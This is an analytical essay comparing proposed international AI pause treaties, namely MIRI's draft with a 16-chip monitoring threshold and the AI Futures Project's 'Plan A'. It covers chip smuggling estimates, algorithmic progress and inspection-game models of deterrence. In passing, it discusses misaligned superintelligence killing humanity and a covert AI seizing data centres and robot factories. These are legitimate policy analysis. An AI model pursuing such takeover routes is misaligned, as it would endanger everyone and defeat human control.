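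Uncertainty about where the danger begins is another reason for caution. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the cliff is getting closer but can't see the edge, and so should brake early.

None of this requires a decisive strategic advantage. Scher argued in the talk that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would kill its makers along with everyone else. If so, a government that cheats has nothing to gain, and inspections are needed mainly because some governments will not believe this. A government that expects to control a superintelligence would want strict checks because it would fear a rival getting one first. It could agree on the standard with a government that accepts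 Scher's argument, even though their reasons differ. A government persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the effects of AI to spread slowly, would probably reject the standard.

The evidence for such a large L is mostly expert opinion. The authors cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The authors think even 10% is far too high. That is a reasonable argument for a halt, but it does not establish what the chip limit should be. To set the limit, negotiators would need to know the chance that a project with 17 chips ends in superintelligence, and nobody has a good estimate.

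The authors also do not propose the strictest measure their argument would support. They note that if states decommissioned all AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft instead accepts some risk. It keeps the chips because they are useful, and it leaves clusters of 16 or fewer unmonitored because the authors judge that training on that scale "probably poses minimal risk".

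### How small a dangerous project can be

A worst-case standard needs a minimum size for a dangerous project, because inspectors cannot look for everything. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 chips, partly because smaller clusters are increasingly infeasible to find. The minimum was eight chips in the August talk, and they say it might have to return to eight. With 2025 algorithms, 16 chips would take two years to reach the training limit, which they consider impractical for a cheat. They also estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, so unrecorded chips may not be scarce.

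The larger problem is that algorithms improve. The authors use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so the cluster that inspectors must be able to find shrinks at the same rate. After 30 months, one H100 could do what took 16 at the start. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests of AI on a single scale, has a central estimate of sixfold a year. That would shorten the 30 months to 19, though the paper's estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

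MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, at which the change would take eight months. But that estimate measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. A covert project heading for superintelligence would have no earlier model to match.

Some evidence suggests that small projects benefit less from algorithmic progress. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over about a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend on scale and could be only 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, though one H100 could finish a run that small in under a minute. For runs of about 10²² FLOP, where the draft's monitoring begins, the same paper estimates a gain of roughly 3,360-fold, or 2.3-fold a year. The lower limit still falls, though perhaps more slowly than the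 headline rates suggest. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and they do not think governments should monitor those.

All these rates date from when the research was legal. The research ban is supposed to slow them, and the 16-chip threshold depends on it doing so. In his 2026 paper, Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable", and the draft would not require them to be in a declared facility.

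A hidden research group would face other obstacles. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones hold up takes larger clusters, which are easier to detect. Scher also guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He is still unsure how easy the ban would be to verify, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

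Interviewing researchers helps only while people do the research. Once AI systems can do that research, a covert project needs only chips and a capable model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could then keep accelerating without more chips or staff, roughly the position of a hidden site. In Tadepalli's model, it can do so only if AI takes over the remaining research tasks fast enough and the work it does per chip also increases fast enough.

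The second condition is the close call. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency has been growing by about 0.92 a year and research effort by 0.86, a ratio of 1.07 with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress would slow down if the ratio were below 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulated cases, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and this input contributes more uncertainty than all the others combined.

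The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which a small hidden site would lack, so it may overestimate the danger of covert projects. But a worst-case standard has to allow for the top of the range, where a project could become dangerous while staying too small to detect.

### The price of the halt

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's main drawbacks. The world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak sensitive information. The United States would also give up its lead. They think that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. How much the United States would sacrifice by giving up this lead depends on takeoff speed.

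The drafters also admit that governments could abuse the treaty's powers to centralise computing, monitor training and track researchers. Scher's 2026 paper names political repression and the suppression of legitimate research as specific risks. The drafters reply that the present course is worse because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply applies only if those people can control it. If superintelligence would kill everyone, as the drafters mainly fear, the reason to accept the surveillance is to prevent extinction, not to protect liberty.

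### What inspectors would learn

The leak of sensitive information deserves more attention than the others because it affects whether states would accept inspections at all. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who studied why arms control is so rare. They found that the access a state needs to be sure of its rival's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when outside observation is not enough and inspectors must enter places that mix permitted and forbidden work. Satellites can count missile silos without revealing much else, but an inspector who checks whether a fermenter is making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon may also see a company's trade secrets.

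Outsiders can see a large data centre's size and power supply but not its computations. An inspector checking a training run might learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Technology that checks a claim without revealing anything else would help, but in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that most verification methods still needed years of development. They suggested that physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. A strict standard adopted soon would therefore expose more secrets than one adopted later.

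Daley wants inspection systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else they pick up, and that let the inspected state check what inspectors kept. The draft treaty does nearly the opposite for the two leading powers, requiring its technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to American and Chinese intelligence efforts. It allows lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, which would protect secrets but also make those sites good places to hide a covert project.

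According to Daley, these pressures reinforce one another. A state that fears spying limits what inspectors may see, which leaves its rival unsure whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state cite that doubt and demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that finds hidden training runs can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. States must even worry about what future systems could infer from data they hand over today.

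The test-ban talks only partly fit this account. The fear of spying and the doubts both persisted, but Washington asked for fewer inspections as seismologists learned to tell more from a distance. The cycle is therefore not inevitable where outside observation can improve. For AI, such improvement is most likely for very large data centres. Satellites and power records cannot reveal the clusters of 16 to 100 chips that set the draft apart from looser proposals, so Daley's cycle would probably be strongest for those clusters.

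### If nobody will sign

The most serious objection to the draft is that a standard detects nothing if no rival accepts it. The authors concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but they argue that racing to superintelligence is worse than any of the drawbacks they list, and that leaders would find the will if they understood the danger.

This reply works well against someone who wants no agreement, but less well against someone who wants a looser one. Suppose that racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A strict treaty would cut this to 1% but has only a 20% chance of adoption, while a looser treaty would cut it to 4% and has a 50% chance. Pursuing the strict treaty leaves an overall risk of 8.2%, and pursuing the looser one leaves 7%. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this comparison, because it is the same in every case. So the claim that no saving on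 verification can offset extinction does not by itself favour the stricter treaty.

These numbers are invented, and the result would change if the looser treaty left the risk at 8%, because the overall figure would then rise to 9%. Scher and colleagues would presumably expect the risk to stay that high, because they think an agreement without limits on research would fail as algorithms improved, and that a few years' pause might not be long enough. The AI 2040 plan of 2026 is based on the opposite judgment and tolerates a small covert project.

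The paper also outlines a gradual route to the full treaty. States would first issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs, and would accept binding limits later. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would fit the second stage.

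But a gradual route gives states time to prepare to cheat. Scher acknowledged in his talk that a government expecting inspectors in a year might move some chips to a secret site first. The draft would also leave existing models running, and those models would be more powerful by the time the treaty took effect. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. The draft assumes that existing models cannot contribute much to building superintelligence, which its authors thought was still true in August 2025. If that stops being true before the treaty takes effect, inspectors will have to monitor what AI systems are used for as well as how developers train them, and the authors are unsure whether that is possible.

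## The 2026 "Plan A" proposal: tolerating a small covert project

AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. The plan accepts a risk of China hiding half a million chips, whereas MIRI's researchers had proposed eight months earlier to track down every cluster of more than 16. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's six authors include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It describes, year by year, a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

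Plan A still predicts the fast takeoff of *AI 2027* and holds that a lead could be decisive. It tolerates a small covert project because, it argues, the project would have too few chips to move quickly, which would give other countries more than ten years to find it or stay ahead of it. Someone who expects an explosive takeoff can therefore accept this tolerance standard if the claim about chips is right.

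### How the deal would work

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan himself, describes the deal in three steps. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would then locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres that are too large and use too much electricity to hide, and manufacturers' sales records would lead to many of the others. Finally, the governments would move all the chips they found into licensed data centres, where each side could send auditors and install monitoring equipment. Alexander says this equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

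After an initial pause, companies would resume training better models in the early 2030s, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they would stop when the models were about as capable as the most gifted humans. They would then use those models to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, before anyone built something smarter.

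The plan also requires "total research transparency." According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, outsiders could see almost everything a company's own researchers can see, including training code and model designs. The main exception is a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. Outside scientists could then check directly whether a company was following a rule, instead of sending it questionnaires and waiting for its lawyers to approve the answers.

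Plan A would place each side's data centres where the other side could destroy them, to discourage either from withdrawing. It calls this mutually assured compute destruction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

Alexander gives several reasons for not stretching the deal out over fifty years. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let a university laboratory do dangerous training. The hidden chips are another reason, because if a covert project needs a little over ten years to become decisive, the legal programme has to reach its goal before then. The plan faces this deadline only because it tolerates some cheating.

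### How much China could hide

Plan A's supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates that, if both governments do their work competently, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The supplement gives an 80% chance that the true figure lies in that range, which presumably leaves about a 10% chance that China could hide more. Alexander's summary says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is roughly the top of the supplement's range.

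The estimate is of how much China could hide before the evidence became unambiguous. American intelligence might well suspect a smaller project, and the President would have to decide whether to act on that suspicion.

In a branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The team's median estimate is higher, at 1.5 million, but one member noted in the discussion under AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that this figure does not yet account for the chance of detection. According to the same post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain about them.

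### Why half a million chips might be too few

In the version of the scenario where nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives in 2031, about a year after the pause begins, whereas in the covert branch it arrives in about 2044. A reader could not understand why a secret project would need more than ten years to do one year's work when it could read everyone else's research.

AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the covert project would have very little of it. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research. The covert project's half a million would be 0.25% of the total. It is fairer to compare them with the 100 million used for research, since a covert project would presumably do only research, and it would have one chip for every 200 of those.

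It would not be 200 times slower, because researchers with fewer chips choose their experiments more carefully. The authors' best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing power makes the takeoff six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same rule holds for larger cuts, the speed of research is proportional to

C^0.78

where C is the computing power available and 0.78 is the logarithm of 6 to base 10. A project with 1/200 of the chips would then be about 62 times slower.

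That is much slower than the scenario's own covert project, probably because companies in a race do not pool their chips. Suppose that the leading company has a fifth of the research total, or 20 million. The table shows how many years a covert project would need for work that would take its legal competitors one year without the deal:

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of world total | Years needed, against all 100 million research chips | Years needed, against one company with 20 million |
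|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 62 | 18 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 26 | 7.5 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 16 | 4.6 |
| 6 million | 3% | 9 | 2.5 |

These are rough extrapolations from a single guess about a tenfold cut, but the last column roughly matches the covert branch, where the project takes 14 years. It also suggests that the plan has less room for error than the headline ratio implies. A project with 1.5 million chips, the proposal's median estimate before detection, would finish in under eight years, and one at the top of the proposal's range would finish in under five, both before the 2040 deadline.

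The slowdown applies even if takeoff is explosive. In the equation used earlier, dA/dt = cA^β, computing power affects c. Dividing c by 18 makes every stage of the curve last 18 times as long, whatever the value of β. "Plan A" can therefore predict that an unrestricted race would end in an explosion within about a year and still tolerate a hidden site.

A slow project also gives inspectors more chances to find it. If they have a 10% chance each year, they have a 77% chance over 14 years but only about 38% over 4.6. The authors expect better tools to arrive along the way, such as reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can check a site without revealing its secrets. They say these would make everyone very confident by 2040 that no covert project existed. One author put the chance that lie detectors would work at about two in three, but said they were not essential to the case for Plan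 A. The authors think inspectors would very likely find a project of 500,000 chips even without the new tools, though they are less sure of that. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, notes that AI will be weakest at enforcement when the deal starts, which is also when diversion is easiest.

For the ratio to mean slow progress, the hidden stock of chips must also stay small, and the project must not start with somebody else's best model. Joint control of the factories deals with the first requirement, and chip failures may help, since one reader thought most chips would fail after about five years of use. The second requirement is harder to meet, because a project that stole a leading model's weights would skip years of work, and one that trained its own model on a leading model's answers (distillation) might skip some of them. The scenario assumes that governments soon become confident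 that they can prevent theft. AI Futures Project admits that the plan depends to some extent on governments eventually agreeing that they can, and lists better limits on distillation as an open problem.

The danger of a covert project also depends on how good everyone else's AI is. One Plan A author argued that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A, because legal models would keep improving, but might give a large one under an indefinite halt. Under such a halt, a covert project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient by 2040, while legal AI had not improved. This partly explains why Plan A can tolerate so many more hidden chips than the MIRI draft, which tries to stop legal progress.

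### What smugglers have already managed

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) provides the best outside check on the proposal's estimate. It estimates that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

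Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with chips diverted from legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI adjusts that figure for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each sells. The medians are about 530,000 for the first and 700,000 for the second. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but both are sensitive to guesses. The largest uncertainty in the first estimate is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion, and says the evidence can't rule out 10% or 80%.

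Private smugglers have thus probably already moved more chips than the scenario's covert project would have. The plan's estimate could still be right, because the world's stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI's figures imply a stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. 660,000 is about 3% of that, but would be only 0.33% of the 200 million that the scenario expects three years later. Even the top of Epoch AI's range would be 0.8%. But if smuggling keeps pace with the stock and 3% is still missing when the deal starts, the hidden total would be 6 million and the last row of the table would apply.

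The comparison could overestimate or underestimate how many chips China could hide. Smuggled chips are scattered among companies that bought them to run their businesses, and the Chinese government would have to collect them without anyone noticing. Older ones will have worn out by 2029. But the smugglers had no help from a government trying to hide chips for a single purpose, and China can also divert chips from its own factories before any joint inspectors arrive.

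The smuggling cases also show how sales records can fail. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia later counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI treats the case as unproven and says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China. Even if none did, roughly 50,000 missing processors are a problem for anyone trying to account for 98.5% of the world's chips.

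Alexander also makes a slip when he writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection. The 1.5% that could be hidden is a share of the world's chips. If 660,000 chips were 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, as Epoch AI's numbers imply, China had about 9% of the total. Hiding 1.5% of the world's chips would then mean hiding about a sixth of its own, which would be harder to do quietly and would look much worse if discovered.

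### If a better algorithm makes chips matter less

The most common objection to Plan A is that someone will find a way to build superintelligence with far fewer chips. One reader feared that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm for superhuman AI on modest hardware, and proposed criminal penalties for spreading such ideas. Another pointed out that, by some estimates, a human brain does about as much computation as a single H100. If so, a project with 1.5 million chips has the hardware to run more than a million minds and lacks only the right program. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously, so the exact number of minds is unreliable.

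Kokotajlo's team replies that Plan A tries hard to slow algorithmic progress. It would have companies improve their models mainly by adding chips, because ideas, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. The team also expects companies to spend less on finding better algorithms if they have to publish the results. A reader reported that Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project had since conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, since transparency might not discourage research enough. The team is open to restricting what researchers may tell each other if governments are willing, but worries that this would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

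That worry is reasonable, but it does not answer the objection. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while in use. Because the company's research is public, the discovery becomes known worldwide, and the two governments eventually agree to ban it. A covert project can then use a technique that legal projects cannot, and the scenario itself calls the technique a potential "huge gift" to secret projects.

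Anyone who makes this objection has to believe that takeoff depends on a few insights, and that after the right one a large stock of chips no longer gives much protection. On that view, no realistic search for hidden chips is good enough, and only research limits like those in the MIRI draft would help. The authors instead think that most progress needs large experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives them some support, since it found that past gains were much smaller for small training runs.

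Open research could undermine the plan even without a sudden breakthrough. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, and covert researchers can copy every improvement, then in just under five years half a million chips could do what 100 million could at the start. If regulation halved the pace of progress, this would take nearly ten years. The comparison is loose because the MIRI figure measures the computation needed to train a model, not the speed of research. One reader doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. He imagined a regulator with 200 staff trying to work out whether an Indian company had published enough detail about a new training method while the President was busy with a war and other matters.

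This version of the objection applies even if takeoff is gradual, as long as better software accounts for much of the progress and the end point is still decisive. In response, AI Futures Project proposes encouraging algorithms that help only at very large scale, which a small site could not exploit. It acknowledges that it does not yet know how to do this.

A cheat might be able to disguise forbidden research as permitted work on a monitored site, without needing a secret data centre. Another reader noted that the plan gives precise targets for verifying declared chips but no comparable figure for how much research could be hidden this way. According to this reader, a footnote to the plan's transparency proposal concedes that such concealment is possible.

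### Chips that could go back to research

The researcher Tom Davidson objects to the legal chips rather than the hidden ones. Under Plan A, companies would continue building data centres, but rules would keep them from using the chips for the most dangerous research. Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder" because, if the deal collapsed, their owners could quickly use all of them for an intelligence explosion.

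The authors take this seriously, and in a follow-up post they suggest a version of the plan that limits chips instead of algorithms, which they say would be easier to enforce. In the main plan, the threat to destroy data centres is supposed to keep a government that leaves the deal from using its stockpile. The threat works only if the other side acts in the short time before that government has got what it needs from the chips, and is willing to lose its own data centres too.

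Davidson's objection holds only if takeoff is fast. If AI capability takes decades to translate into power, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a collapse of the deal would return the two countries to ordinary competition with many spare chips. But if an intelligence explosion takes months, the spare chips could make it much faster than the one the deal prevented.

Shrinking the legal research stock would reduce this danger but increase the danger from a covert project. If the stock were cut from 100 million chips to 10 million, a covert project with 500,000 chips would have one for every 20 legal ones instead of one for every 200. The covert project would work no faster than before, but the legal projects would have a smaller margin over it.

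One reader wanted to go further and dismantle the chip factories and the machines that equip them. He estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years if the agreement failed. A Plan A co-author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but argued that hidden chips would be worth more after a shutdown. The reader replied that a covert AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could take over the huge data centres and robot factories that the plan allows. Without them, it would have to build its own, and satellites would probably see the construction. His reply is more convincing for an AI that needs factories than for one that could do damage through computer networks.

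### Whether both governments would sign

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published soon after the plan, argues that the two governments would agree to very little besides mutual vulnerability. The plan explains how each could see and destroy the other's data centres but has no procedure for settling disputes by other means. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In the episode about continual learning, the President and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban.

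He also thinks the analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, whereas evidence of a dangerous AI project would probably consist of experts disagreeing with each other. A government might also destroy the other side's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example because its own economy depended less on chips.

One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that even a loose arrangement, in which governments can see each other's research and handle each case as it arises, is better than no agreement. He may well be right, but the critic's point was that governments might not sign something so loose.

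It is also uncertain whether China would want a deal. The plan assumes it would, because it is behind and fears that the gap will become fatal. The critic puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and is unsure whether it will grow, whether takeoff will be fast enough for eight months to matter, or whether China would recognise the danger if it were. The author concedes that China would have much less reason to sign if it caught up, or if it failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He adds that the United States would then have more reason to sign, since the side that is falling behind generally gains most from a deal.

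This makes Plan A attractive to a follower who believes in a fast takeoff and to a leader who fears losing control of its own AI. A leader who believes in a fast takeoff but expects to control the result would have to give up the decisive advantage it expects to gain. Planned Obsolescence, which supports the plan, says that open research alone would erase a large part of the United States' lead over China. A follower who expects a slow takeoff has little to gain from letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

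A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would gain by signing the deal and running a covert project anyway, because the deal would slow the United States whether or not the project succeeded. This argument applies even if a hidden site progresses slowly, so a reply has to rely on the chance of being caught and the consequences that follow. Gan examines these for Plan A's pause in the "agreement clock" model.

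The published estimate also covers only what China could hide. Beijing would want the same figure for the United States, which owns far more chips and could probably hide half a million of them more easily. Alexander explains that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices, while its rivals cheat when they have reason to. Chinese negotiators are unlikely to share that assumption.

### Why the start date matters

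If a covert project is 18 times slower than an unrestricted one, the time it needs depends on how close the world was to superintelligence when the deal began. It would need 18 years if the deal began a year before the intelligence explosion would otherwise have ended, four and a half years if the deal began three months before, and 18 months if it began one month before. Eighteen months is less than the two years the monitoring equipment might take to develop.

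The scenario starts the deal about a year before AI systems can fully automate coding. According to Plan A, covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal started after that point, and less worrying if it started well before. With a later start, the hidden site would have better models to do its research from the beginning, and the same percentage of missing chips would be a larger number because the world's stock would have grown. Someone who expects progress to stay gradual has less reason to hurry, since a year's delay would shorten the response window only a little.

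The 0.1% to 1.4% range assumes that China starts diverting chips one year in advance, so three years of negotiations would give it more time to prepare than the range allows for. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview recorded in late July, Kokotajlo argued that superintelligence is probably only a few years away. If he is right, the two governments would have to start building monitoring equipment well before they agreed on what to monitor. His team also expects political will for a deal to grow as AI disrupts more of ordinary life, so governments may be most willing to sign when a covert project would need the least time.

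## The "agreement clock" model: how much detection deters cheating when the prize is uncertain

A government tempted to sign a pause and then cheat has to weigh the potential gain against the chance of exposure and its consequences. Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, written at the RAND Corporation during the test-ban talks, that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. He also distinguished responses that merely restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty from those that go further. The obvious response to a covert AI project is to restart one's own programme, which only restores the race, so deterrence has to come mostly from the chance of detection.

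### Inspection games

Two years later, Dresher (1962), also at RAND, modeled the use of scarce inspections as a mathematical game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. An inspector has fewer inspections than there are occasions for cheating, such as suspicious tremors under a test ban. The other state can cheat on one of those occasions and sees each inspection as it happens.

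The smallest case has two occasions to cheat and one inspection. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, analyses a version in which the inspector scores 1 for catching a violation, 0 for missing one and, say, ½ if there is none. Suppose the inspector checks the first occasion with probability x. If the other state cheats at once, the inspector scores x on average. If it waits, the inspector scores 0 when the inspection has been used and ½ when it is still available, which averages (1 − x)/2. The two averages are equal at x = 1/3, where the other state gains nothing from its choice of timing. The inspector should usually save the inspection for the second occasion, because using it on the first leaves the other state free to cheat afterwards.

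This makes a fixed quota weaker than it looks. Let a successful violation be worth 1 to the violator and a detected one −1. In the formula that von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, restates from Dresher, a violator facing m inspections on n occasions can expect to gain

C(n−1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. With thirteen tremors a year, as in the earlier test-ban example, and seven inspections, a random draw would catch a single test 54% of the time. That ought to deter a violator who has as much to lose as to gain. But one who can count inspections still expects to gain 0.14, because the inspector may run out of them. With three inspections the figure is 0.58.

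Dresher's model assumed that the inspector and the violator had exactly opposite interests. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) dropped that assumption and let the inspector announce in advance how likely it was to inspect. The other state cannot announce its own odds of cheating, because it would have to admit that it might violate the agreement. Von Stengel finds that if the inspector can commit to its announced odds, the other state complies for as long as any inspections remain.

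The commitment matters because successful deterrence makes inspections look like a waste of money, and if they stop, the rival can cheat. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found a related paradox that governments will use verification technology less often the better it is. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, the standard survey of the field, conclude that a model in which the inspector announces its strategy and sticks to it is a natural fit for inspection. An AI agreement could secure this commitment by making both governments pay for monitoring in advance.

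### The deterrence threshold

Without the complications of timing, three payoffs determine how much detection a treaty needs. Let C be what a state gets by complying, T what it gets by cheating successfully, and R what it gets from the open race that follows if its rival finds out. If the chance of detection is p, cheating pays (1 − p)T + pR on average. Complying is at least as good when

p ≥ p* = (T − C)/(T − R)

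*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition in terms of the gain from cheating, T − C, and the loss from exposure, C − R. It also applies this reasoning to ticket inspections in Munich, where a passenger has no reason to dodge the fare if the chance of a check times the fine is at least the ticket price. A transport company can therefore make up for a shortage of inspectors by raising the fine.

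If C is 2.5 and R is 1, in arbitrary units, the threshold is 32% when successful cheating (T) is worth 3.2, 83% when it is worth 10, and 98.5% when it is worth 100. Harsher penalties, such as Ikle's responses beyond restoration, would lower the threshold. With T at 10, sanctions that cut R from 1 to −5 would lower it from 83% to 50%, but it is unclear what sanctions could do that to a nuclear-armed economic power.

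Nobody knows T for AI, and a small chance of a huge prize has a large effect. Consider a government which thinks that a covert lead would probably be worth 3.2 but has a 1% chance of being decisive and worth 100. Its average estimate of T is about 4.2, which puts the threshold at 53%. If it thinks the chance is 10%, the threshold is 87%. (This assumes that the government goes by averages. A more cautious one would be easier to deter.)

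Deterrence depends on how much the would-be violator thinks a lead is worth. Suppose the leader expects the fast takeoff described in *AI 2027*, while the follower agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI spreads slowly. A 32% chance of detection might be enough to deter the follower, but the leader would probably demand far more and might get no agreement at all. If their beliefs were reversed, the leader would be content with 32%, and the follower, which would now think a lead is worth 100, would sign and cheat. The second case is more dangerous because the leader's own assessment would give it no reason to expect cheating.

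The leader's beliefs instead determine how much it fears a failure of deterrence. A government that thinks a rival's lead would end its independence will worry about even a small chance that the rival will take the lead, even if it is confident that the rival is not tempted to cheat.

### When inspectors do not know what the rival believes

*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) says that earlier models of treaty verification allowed for unreliable evidence but assumed that each side knew the other's payoffs exactly, which game theorists call complete information. One way to relax this assumption was to maximise "excess deterrence", presumably the margin by which the rival prefers to comply. A margin protects against errors in estimating T, but it helps less when the estimates differ by a factor of thirty.

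Averaging the estimates can also mislead. Suppose the inspector thinks it equally likely that the rival values a breakout at 3.2 or at 10. The average is 6.6, for which the threshold is a 73% chance of detection. But that would deter only the first kind of rival, which a 32% chance would also deter. The second kind needs 83%. For deterrence, the inspector should choose either 32% or 83%, because any level in between deters no more than 32% does. If the rival's possible beliefs were spread evenly between the two values, each extra point of detection would add a little more deterrence. Opinion about takeoff is probably somewhere between these cases, with distinct camps and some people in the middle.

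The payoffs matter less for deciding how to use the available inspections. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives the example of a facility that inspectors check fully at the end of each year and once by surprise after three, six or nine months. The inspectors should choose those dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A diversion of material then goes undetected for 5.5 months on average, whether it starts at the beginning of the year or after three or six months. The state will comply if its loss from exposure is more than 11/6 times its gain from each undetected quarter. The inspectors can use the same plan whether or not this condition holds, which helps because Avenhaus and Krieger say that such payoffs can often be estimated only roughly or not at all.

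So without knowing what a state wants, technical experts can work out when to inspect but not how much inspection is enough. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that administrators at the IAEA tried to use a single detection probability for states with different incentives. Carl Bennett, an American statistician, said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". An AI agreement that set one detection probability for both leader and follower would have the same problem.

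### How the clock works

The payoffs of 2.5, 1 and 3.2 come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which combines the deterrence threshold with a model of how quickly a secret programme could catch up. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two governments would keep supporting a pause like the one in Plan A. In his main example, the pause is planned to last 36 months and the follower starts six months behind.

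The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning that it picks up methods the leader has already developed. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If research speed stays constant, the time the follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped is

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

where G is the gap in capability, δ the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a the speed of the follower's own research. Gan sets the inputs so that catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lead.

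Those 12 months are the leader's response window at the start of the pause. The window then shrinks because both sides keep adding chips, even though neither is supposed to be improving its models. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that began one year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would take 5.7 months. These times are much shorter than the 14 years in Plan A's covert branch, partly because Gan's follower runs its normal research programme in secret rather than a small hidden site. It also only has to overtake a paused leader, not reach superintelligence.

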